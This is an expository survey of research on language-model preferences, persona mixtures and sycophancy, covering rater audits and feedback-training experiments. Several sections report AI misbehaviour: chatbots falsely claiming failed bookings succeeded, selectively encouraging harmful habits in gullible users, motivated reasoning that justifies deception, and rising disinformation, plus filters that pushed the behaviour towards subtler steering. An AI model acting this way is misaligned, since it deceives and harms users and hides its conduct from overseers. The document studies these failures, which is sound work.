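A model with several preference orderings can look as if it has none when it is questioned repeatedly. Suppose that each time it answers, it presents one of three personas with equal probability. One persona ranks the options A-B-C, another B-C-A, and the third C-A-B. Each persona is consistent, but over many answers the model will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A about two-thirds of the time, so its majority choices form a cycle.

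A researcher now asks the model to choose between each pair of options 300 times. The A-B-C and C-A-B personas choose A over B, so A wins about 200 to 100. The A-B-C and B-C-A personas choose B over C, so B wins by about the same margin. The B-C-A and C-A-B personas choose C over A, so C does too. The majorities form a cycle, though no persona has cyclical preferences.

Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these choices makes the model appear indifferent, even though none of its personas is. Each option wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same score, and the formula predicts a 50% win rate for every pair when the true rates are 67% and 33%.

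Whether the answers form a cycle depends on how long a persona lasts. If the model draws a new persona for every answer, its answers to the three pairs will form a cycle one-third of the time, compared with one-quarter for coin tosses. If it keeps one persona for a whole conversation, each conversation gives a consistent ranking and the cycle appears only when the researcher pools conversations. A researcher can therefore look for personas by asking about all three pairs in the same conversation, although the model might also stay consistent because its earlier answers are part of its input.

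In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found cycles in models' choices that a single noisy ranking couldn't explain. They suggest treating a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". Its training text comes from millions of people with incompatible values, and the annotators who rate its answers may also apply different values, so several consistent rankings could survive in one model. Majority voting can turn consistent individual rankings into a cycle, an observation they trace to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century, and to Condorcet, who later formalised it as the voting paradox.

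Pooling can also hide disagreement. If a model presents an A-B-C persona 60% of the time and a C-B-A persona 40% of the time, the majorities give an A-B-C ranking, but four users in ten get an answer from a persona with the opposite ranking. As Chawla and colleagues point out, each user receives only one sampled response, so a stable average doesn't mean that users have similar experiences. The mixture is still detectable in the pairwise results. A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, whereas Bradley-Terry scores that gave 60% for the first two pairs would give 69% for A against C.

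### Trading in circles across conversations

The usual argument that inconsistent preferences are harmful is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that together leave it worse off. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives an example with pizza. A diner prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. Starting with mushroom, the diner pays a penny to switch to pineapple, then switches for free to onion and back to mushroom, ending with the original slice and one penny less. Any of the six consistent rankings of the toppings would prevent this.

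A chatbot can be vulnerable to a money pump even if its preferences contain no cycle in any single conversation. Suppose it controls the city's only draft budget, and each amendment costs the city $50. It replaces housing with the tax cut when talking to the conservative, then changes the draft back when talking to the organiser. After ten rounds the city has spent $1,000 and has the draft it started with.

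This works because the draft and the bank account carry over from one conversation to the next. The chatbot doesn't have to remember anything, and forgetting makes it easier to exploit, because if it could see the earlier amendments it might refuse to pay for another. The exploiter also needs some control over the context. That is easy to get if the chatbot believes whatever users say about themselves, since one person could then pose as both residents.

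An exploiter gains nothing by posing as different users to a chatbot that only gives opinions and starts each conversation afresh, because the chatbot holds no draft and pays no fees. Consulting it first as a conservative and then as an organiser is like consulting two advisers who disagree. An agent with access to shared files and accounts is more exposed, because the effects of its choices can carry over between conversations.

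Even a money pump doesn't prove that the agent is inconsistent, because its choices may be consistent under a different description of what it prefers. Someone who pays to ride a roller coaster ends up where she started with less money, but the operator hasn't exploited her if the ride was worth the fare. Similarly, if the chatbot's aim is to please whoever it is talking to, it achieved that aim in each of the twenty conversations. The city is still $1,000 poorer, so the people who deploy such a chatbot have reason to worry about the pump whichever description is right.

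An agent without a consistent ranking could still escape a money pump by refusing to restore a draft it has already paid to replace. *There are no coherence theorems* makes the broader claim that no theorem shows that agents must either act as if they maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a strategy worse than another available one.

Training could still push a model towards consistency if it penalised the losses. User ratings don't do this when each resident rates only their own conversation. Both residents like what they heard and don't see the contradiction or the total bill. A developer who scored the model on the city's budget after all twenty conversations would penalise it for the wasted $1,000.

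### Whose values a chatbot states

Another response to the puzzle is that preferences belong to a character, and one network can produce many characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic. They don't claim the view is original and list several forerunners, including janus (2022) and Shanahan and colleagues (2023).

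A language model first learns to predict text, and predicting a story well requires some model of the people in it. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and the model has David write a lukewarm reference. To write that, the network has to model David's ambition, but it doesn't need any ambition of its own, and it could also write a David who helps Linda. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the chatbot's user reads. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and values to the Assistant, much as a reader does to David, while attributing them to the network is more doubtful.

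On this view, the stated value "the tax cut is best" belongs to whichever character is speaking. That leaves at least three possibilities for the residents' conversations. The Assistant may be one polite character with settled views, one character who flatters everybody, or a different character in each conversation. These correspond to the fixed-values, approval and several-orderings readings, so the persona account is compatible with all three. But it changes what consistency would mean, because two characters can hold opposite rankings without either being inconsistent.

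Marks and colleagues also predict that when training rewards an answer, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would give that answer in that situation. Rewarding praise of the tax cut in one conversation and praise of housing in another could therefore strengthen a single flatterer who would say both things. It could also teach the network to present a sincere conservative to one resident and a sincere progressive to the other. The rewarded answers might be identical in both cases, so only the model's behaviour in new situations could show which of these training had produced.

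Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme they consider, the network is an agent with its own purposes that plays the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it works like an operating system running a simulation, with no purposes beyond simulating the character accurately. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* argues that the effect of common alignment techniques depends on which is closer to the truth. The budget question depends on this too, because an agent behind the mask might have one ordering that neither resident ever hears, whereas if the network is only running a simulation, there is no further ordering behind the character's answers.

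*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from models' internal activity. The researchers had two open models choose between pairs of tasks and fitted a utility score to each task. They then trained a probe, a formula applied to a model's internal activity, to predict the scores fitted to the default Assistant's choices. When they instructed the model to adopt an evil persona, its scores correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15). The same probe still predicted the evil persona's scores, with a modest correlation of 0.24. In one of the models, they also added the probe's direction to the internal activity for one task and subtracted it for the other. Reversing the signs moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%, on average across six personas.

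These results suggest that the personas partly share a way of representing preferences, while the ranking changes with the persona. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that all the personas lean towards a common set of preferences, as they might if a single agent were playing all of them. That counts somewhat against a hidden ordering, although the probe could miss preferences that the model represents in a more complicated way. The researchers also assigned the personas through explicit instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a passing remark about property taxes would change the ranking.

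## Audits of what raters and arena voters prefer

Training on ratings can teach a chatbot to side with both residents in the budget question only if people tend to choose answers that side with the user. Researchers have tested whether they do by checking which kind of answer won in stored comparisons.

### Which features of an answer predict a win

Much of the case that people reward agreement goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on about two dozen features, including truthfulness, writing quality, friendliness and concision. Two of the features were agreement with the user's stated beliefs and agreement with the user's implied beliefs.

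The researchers then fitted a logistic regression,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight the regression estimates for that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score difference computed from labelled features. Because the regression includes all the features at once, the weight on agreement estimates how much agreement helps an answer win when both answers are equally truthful, friendly and well structured.

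The regression predicted which answer people preferred in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative manner predicted the choice better in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

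The regression doesn't distinguish justified agreement with the user from unjustified agreement. When a user's claim is correct, an answer that confirms it is both true and consistent with the user's belief. The truthfulness label separates truth from agreement only when the claim can be checked, and many of the beliefs and preferences that users express can't be.

### Convincing falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters on 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they had a model write 4,096 deceptive paragraphs supporting it and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The alternatives were a correction without an explanation ("I don't think that's right") and a correction with one.

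The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the deceptive paragraph above the bare correction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence about agreement, because the deceptive paragraph was polished and the bare correction was a single short sentence. The full correction usually scored higher than the deceptive paragraph, but on the hardest of eight difficulty levels, the deceptive paragraph scored higher for 45% of misconceptions.

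Five crowdworkers compared each deceptive paragraph with a full correction, without looking anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user who held the misconception, so a worker who chose the falsehood was probably fooled by it. The experiment therefore measures how well raters spot errors, not how much they like being agreed with. Better-informed raters would help with misconceptions, but not with the resident who wants a tax cut, because wanting one is not an error.

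### Separating warranted agreement from sycophancy

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) set out to measure only inappropriate agreement. They call agreement inappropriate when an answer endorses a claim, a preference or the user's view of himself that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

Their grader, a language model, first labels each of the user's claims as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then gives the answer's response to the claim an agreeability score on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge (0) through neutral (3) to explicit validation (6). A separate yes-or-no flag combines the label and the score to mark inappropriate agreement, such as explicit validation of a false claim.

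The flag can also apply to answers that never say the user is right. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the answer describes the science as "complex and still debated". The experts who labelled the example judged this clearly sycophantic because it treats a settled question as open. The claim that a tax cut is the best use of a surplus would probably count as contested or value-based. Under the guidelines, answers should present a balance of perspectives on contested claims, and engage respectfully with value-based claims without validating or challenging them.

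Three of the researchers checked the grader by labelling 299 answers, resolving disagreements by discussion where they could. The grader matched the majority label on 92% of them. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged an answer that the majority did not, so it probably overcounts inappropriate agreement. It also matched the labels experts had agreed on for 92.9% of another 99 answers, none of which were among the grader's examples.

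### The margins in three datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to Chatbot Arena votes, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the five-country dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those where the user made at least one claim. Community Alignment's annotators chose among four answers, so the researchers split each choice into pairs.

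Their main measure is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Margin | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Equally agreeable | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

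Ties, where both answers were equally agreeable, were the most common result in all three datasets. They also reduce the margins, because raters can't reward agreement when neither answer is more agreeable. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

When the researchers repeated the analysis with two other language models as graders, every margin stayed positive. But any two graders agreed on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or that the two were level, only 54% to 61% of the time. Random grading errors would make the measured margins smaller than the true ones, while errors the graders share could move them either way.

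The researchers suggest that the datasets differ partly because people were asked for different judgements. Arena voters pick whichever answer they like, HH-RLHF crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment annotators were asked to apply their own values. The margin in Community Alignment's English portion was only +0.7%, so language does not explain the difference. The comparison neither supports nor refutes the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment has the smallest margin even though its annotators rated answers to their own prompts for part of the data, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

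### Where people reward agreement

The margins vary with the kind of claim the user made. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report these among others:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
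| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for validating answers is weak, and much of it comes from valid claims, where a good answer ought to agree. On claims that call for correction, the direction of the preference varies by dataset. The researchers conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. That explanation predicts a broad preference for validation, with the clearest evidence on claims that call for correction.

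This conclusion fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena. In HH-RLHF, the margin on invalid moral claims is less than a quarter of the margin on valid factual ones. In Chatbot Arena, invalid moral claims have the largest margin in the table. Margins in single cells are uncertain because the researchers included any cell with more than 100 comparisons, and chance alone could shift the margin in a cell that small by more than ten points. But contested moral claims, the category closest to the budget question, also have one of the arena's larger margins.

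The arena margin also varied with users' openness to disagreement, which the grader rated low when the user seemed defensive or treated the matter as settled. On contested claims, the margin was +18.8% for users with low openness and +6.0% for those with medium openness. On invalid claims from users who invited criticism, it was −3.5%, so these voters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. A chatbot would therefore win more arena votes by adjusting to how much disagreement each user will accept than by agreeing with everyone.

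The stakes of the claim had no consistent effect. In Chatbot Arena, the margin rose from 7.8% for low-stakes claims to 16.3% for high-stakes claims, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%.

### Why a small margin can still matter

The yes-or-no flag is a narrower test than the agreeability score because it excludes warranted agreement. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred answer was flagged in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected answer was flagged in 8.8%. When exactly one answer was flagged, voters chose it 55% of the time, compared with 58% for HH-RLHF and 50% for Community Alignment.

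Suppose raters chose the inappropriately agreeing answer at the arena's 55% rate in every such pair for some prompt. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula for tracing bias from ratings to the policy, the reward gap would be ln(10.9 / 8.8), or about 0.21. A model that gave such answers half the time before training would then give them about 55% of the time at β = 1 and 74% at β = 5. The real gap differs from prompt to prompt and sometimes favours correction, so an average margin can't predict the result of training, but a small margin doesn't imply a small effect.

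Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when a dataset rewards agreement because users' claims are valid, it may teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. They recommend checking datasets by validity, openness and subject, then reweighting them so that they don't push models to agree when users need correcting. They also recommend more representative pools of annotators.

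### Length, formatting and positive tone

An agreeable answer may win for reasons other than agreement. It may be longer, better laid out or more cheerful, or it may come from a better model, since the two answers in an arena battle usually come from different models. The margins in the Meta study are raw counts, not corrected for these differences. Sharma and colleagues included structure, concision, friendliness and optimism in their regression, and agreement still predicted a win. But the regression covers only HH-RLHF, where the answers date from 2022 or earlier.

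Li and colleagues controlled for style features in the arena's votes. Length had the largest effect, and headings, bold type and lists had much smaller ones. The adjusted score estimates how a model would do against a rival whose answers had the same length and formatting.

If agreeable answers also tend to sound positive, the tone term that LMArena later added will remove some of the advantage they get from agreeing. It won't remove the advantage of an answer that endorses the tax cut in a neutral tone. The adjustment also changes only the ranking, not the votes, so a developer who trains a reward model directly on the votes will still reward length and cheerfulness along with everything else that voters liked.

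### Advice and emotional support

Requests for personal advice often contain no claim that a grader could check. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for these cases, ELEPHANT. The paper defines social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's "face", a sociological term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in an interaction. The benchmark scores five behaviours: emotional validation, moral endorsement, indirect language, suggesting ways to cope with the situation but not ways to change it, and accepting the user's framing.

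Two of these, emotional validation and indirect language, concern how the answer is expressed, while the other three concern what it says. This is close to the distinction between tone and stated value. A rater who prefers an answer that opens with sympathy may be rewarding only its tone, but one who prefers an answer telling a user he did nothing wrong by leaving his rubbish hanging from a tree in a park is rewarding a moral judgement.

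Cheng and colleagues also ran the benchmark on datasets of human preferences. In the version of the study published at the ICLR conference in 2026, preferred answers had significantly higher rates of social sycophancy than rejected ones across four datasets, but the differences were small, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

The differences may be small because raters seldom see an answer that doesn't preserve face. Cheng and colleagues tested eight models on 3,027 open-ended advice questions. On average, the models offered emotional validation in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for human advisers, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60%. If preference datasets contain similar answers, most comparisons are between two validating answers, and raters' choices are weak evidence of whether people would prefer either one to a blunt human reply.

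### From labels to models and individual voters

These audits describe people's labels, but a model's behaviour also depends on the rest of its training. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. Two of the three rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through their training stages and found that training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

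The audits also pool voters with different values, so a positive margin does not necessarily mean that each side rewards its own view. Suppose that 60% of the users who make a claim about the surplus favour the tax cut, and that every voter picks the answer praising the tax cut, whatever they said themselves. The answer that agrees with the user then wins 60% of the time and loses 40%, a margin of +20%, which is almost exactly the arena's margin on contested moral claims. Yet training on these votes would produce a chatbot that recommends the tax cut to everyone, including the tenants' organiser.

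An auditor could separate the two explanations by splitting the votes by which side the user took. If agreeing answers win among both supporters and opponents of the tax cut, the votes favour tailoring. The margins above are not split this way because the grader records whether an answer agreed with the user, but not which side the user took.

Following individual voters across topics would be harder. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference datasets open to researchers usually contain the prompt, the candidate answers and the choice, but don't reliably identify the rater. Without a rater ID, an auditor can't check whether the person who voted for the tax-cut answer also prefers conservative answers on other subjects, or just liked how that one was written.

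## Training experiments on rating-driven tailoring

Auditing a dataset can show that it rewards agreement, but finding out what a model learns from the data requires training one. Several groups have changed the training signal and compared a model's answers before and after.

According to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), an early study, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022), found that language models tend to confirm their users' beliefs and gave some evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback contributes to this. Williams and colleagues thought it still somewhat unclear how much of the tendency came from that training and how much from the text that models learn from first. In their own experiment, they trained a finished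 chatbot further on simulated user ratings, so any change must come from the extra training.

### A loop of simulated thumbs up and down

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been trained for safety. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's answers.

In each round of training, the chatbot talks to the simulated users, who rate each conversation. The program keeps only the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. It then makes the chatbot's answers in the high-rated conversations more likely and those in the low-rated ones less likely. The updated chatbot starts the next round, and training continues until the ratings stop rising.

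The researchers updated the model with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings better than DPO, which needs two answers to the same prompt, because a user normally sees one answer and rates it. The researchers got similar results from a simpler method that trains the model to imitate only the best conversations, though the model learned more slowly and less reliably.

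The researchers ran the training loop in four settings. In one, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and its booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another, a user wonders whether to try something risky, such as online gambling, and rates the chatbot after acting. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because simulated users who took the risk enjoyed it and gave higher ratings. The researchers concede that this arrangement is unrealistic. These two results show deception and manipulation but not tailoring, because all the users in each setting rewarded the same behaviour.

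### Agreement with whatever view the question implies

In the third setting, which is closer to the budget question, a user asks about a political topic in a way that reveals an opinion. For example, one user worries that schools are rushing to digitise everything and asks whether they should focus more on handwriting and mental arithmetic. Claude wrote prompts for liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right users. The simulated users rewarded agreement, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever stance the question implied, however extreme.

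This is tailoring of the stated value, since no single political position agrees with all four groups. The covariance theorem also predicts this when agreeing answers score higher on every group's prompts.

The chatbot often agreed with users before the training loop began, so training strengthened an existing tendency. GPT-4o-mini rated how far each answer agreed with the user who asked. This did not measure whether the chatbot gave opposite verdicts on the same question to users with opposing views.

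### When only 2% of users reward bad advice

In the fourth setting, the chatbot acts as a therapist. It reads a profile of the user's age, occupation, history and character traits, then a message about a problem such as smoking, gambling or theft. In the first version, every simulated user approved of being encouraged in the habit, and the chatbot learned to encourage it.

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that everyone would rate a therapist this way, so they split the users into two groups. Users whose profiles implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot gave gameable feedback, meaning ratings that harmful or deceptive answers can raise. The rest had profiles that implied independence, and they rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users gave gameable feedback, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful habit in those users and still behaved properly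 with the others. The effect showed little sign of weakening at even smaller percentages.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this pattern earns higher ratings. Suppose gameable users give a thumbs up 90% of the time for encouragement and 20% of the time for sound advice, while other users give one 10% of the time for encouragement and 70% of the time for sound advice. If 2% of users are gameable, a chatbot that gives everyone sound advice earns a thumbs up 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 20% = 69.0% of the time. One that encourages everyone earns 11.6%, and one that encourages only the gameable users earns 70.4%. The last is only slightly better than sound advice for all, but encouraging the gameable users doesn't lower anyone else's ratings.

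To illustrate the result, the researchers gave one trained model two user profiles that differed only in character traits, and it responded differently to each. The particular cue mattered little, as the results held when the profiles no longer described gameable users as gullible.

This is the clearest evidence of tailoring by user in these experiments. The chatbot changed what it recommended, not just how gently it spoke. Good advice can differ between people, but being easily persuaded doesn't make smoking better for someone.

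It is harder to say which of the four readings fits. The behaviour counts against fixed values with varied tone, but it could come from a model that seeks approval or one that switches between value orderings. The researchers had a version trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often accepted deceiving the user for their own benefit. That looks more like a changed view of what is good for this user than a plain pursuit of approval, though written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces an answer. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because the model justified whatever training had rewarded, sometimes by misreading the profile.

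### Why standard sycophancy tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on a toxic-language benchmark and two sycophancy benchmarks from Sharma and colleagues. The scores often didn't change, even for models trained only on users who gave gameable feedback. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original model.

The benchmarks use general-purpose prompts, which don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Sampling real users at random would not help much either, because misbehaviour with 2% of users can change the average score by at most two percentage points. The researchers compare what the model learned to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but here the trigger came from ordinary optimisation of ratings.

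A developer could instead have another language model check the chatbot's answers to prompts like those used in training. In the researchers' tests, this caught the therapist's open encouragement and the extreme political agreement, but it often missed the subtler steering in the booking and risky-advice settings. Outsiders can't easily run this check because they don't have the training prompts.

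### Safety data and filters helped only in part

Williams and colleagues first tried to remedy this by mixing ordinary safety training into every round. They used two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU SafeRLHF, for up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, which made the model look safer than it was.

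The second was a filter: GPT-4o-mini checked each conversation before training and vetoed the harmful ones, regardless of the user's rating. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used vetoed answers as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

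Filters also let borderline cases through. In the therapy and political settings, the veto model removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from examples that had each passed the filter. Similarly, a filter on the budget chatbot might pass answers that each lean only slightly towards the user, and training on many of them could still teach the chatbot to lean towards its users.

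### What simulated users and small models leave unproved

The researchers' instructions determined how the simulated users rated answers, so the experiment shows the effect of training on gameable ratings but doesn't measure how many real people give them. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users is enough to produce the effect. Some people do reward validation, and many rate an answer long before its harm appears. The booking case doesn't depend on users being gullible, because they can't lower a rating for a failure they can't see.

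The therapy setting also made users unusually easy to tell apart, because every prompt included a written character sketch. Such a sketch is closer to a chatbot's stored memories than to a single arena prompt.

Training a model to exploit real users would be costly and raise ethical problems, so the researchers cite a parallel study with human raters (Wen et al., 2024). It found that training on feedback can lead a model to mislead paid annotators about whether its answers to factual and coding questions are correct. This supports the claim that models learn to game human raters, but not that they pick out vulnerable ones, since a model normally has no information about an outside annotator.

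Harmful behaviour also rose when the researchers trained Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. All these models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. A more capable model might be better at spotting gameable users, or it might retain more of its safety training, and we can't tell which from this experiment. The researchers also used ratings as the only reward, except where they added safety data, whereas OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one signal among several when training its withdrawn GPT-4o update.

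### Winning over a mixed audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to please an audience they couldn't see. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, 20 simulated people with different personas read two versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the reasons each reader gave.

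The trained models generally beat their original versions, usually by a few percentage points. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The table shows the share of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Flagged content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
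| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The models behaved worse in nine of the ten comparisons, although they were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell. The paper stresses relative increases, which can sound larger than they are. For example, its 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. The abstract also pairs figures from different runs. Its 4.9% gain in vote share is Llama's with text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation beside it is Qwen's without text feedback.

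El and Zou also tested one result on people, who compared sales pitches from the original Llama model with pitches from the version trained with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), while the simulated audience had chosen them 55.9% of the time. This suggests that simulated readers can reasonably stand in for real ones, at least on average and for product descriptions. The test doesn't show whether they would imitate a small vulnerable group as accurately.

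The experiment shows models pleasing an audience as a whole rather than tailoring messages to individual users. The model had information about the product, candidate or event but not about the reader. All 20 people saw the same two messages, and the model imitated only the one the majority chose. The experiment also doesn't show a change in the model's own stated values. A campaign statement that attacks the "radical progressive left" is written on the candidate's behalf, and the same model might write an equally heated one for his opponent.

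### Judges instructed to value support

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether an AI judge can also end up rewarding agreement when its rubric rewards a pleasant quality. They selected 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, from a catalogue of values observed in real conversations with AI. They chose values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, Claude Opus then wrote one rubric that prioritised it and another that prioritised its opposite.

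The instructions to Claude Opus never mentioned sycophancy, but some of the judge's rubrics rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that challenged the user's position, and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric, using an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and each answer gets an advantage of

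(score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Because of the division, small differences in score can count as much as large ones. In a group scored 6, 6, 6 and 7, the best answer has an advantage of about 1.7, and so does the best answer in a group scored 1, 1, 1 and 9. A judge that only slightly prefers agreement can therefore still push the model towards it, if nothing else separates the answers.

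After 1,000 steps, the models trained on rubrics stressing the value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for the models trained on the opposed rubrics. A model trained with a neutral judge did so in 37.89%. The gap between the two groups was 0.34 points at step 10 and 1.07 points at step 250, and it was still growing at the end. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

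The results were consistent partly because the researchers had picked values likely to show the effect. When they drew 20 values at random, some of the stressed rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that training with a rubric can accidentally increase agreement, but not how often this happens with developers' rubrics. It also used only one small model and one training algorithm.

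The test measured general agreeableness by counting how often a model endorsed claims it should have resisted. It did not compare the model's answers to users who held opposite views. Tailoring could still follow from a rubric that rewards validating "the user's view", because the rubric would reward support for the tax cut in one resident's conversation and for housing in the other's.

### Training for warmth

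In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making a chatbot's tone warmer, as a developer might do to please users, changes anything else. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer answers. The training involved no user ratings.

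The warm models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. When the user stated a false belief, the increase was 11 points.

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 when they expressed admiration or deference towards the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

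Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any fine-tuning would have raised error rates by retraining three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models gave shorter answers, but their error rate was still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length. Most of the warm models also kept their scores on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable.

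The main result is that training aimed only at tone made the models more agreeable. They were also more likely to answer the same question wrongly when the user was sad. This is a limited form of tailoring, because it involves moods and facts rather than political values. The researchers chose tasks with checkable answers and report only early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. The results still matter for anyone trying to separate tone from stated values, because training that changes one may change the other.

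### The training stage at which stated values change

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models' positions on political topics through the whole of their later training, which none of the experiments above did. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and prepared 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, based on prompts written by people in 75 countries. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers averaged these probabilities over each topic's questions to get the model's value on that topic.

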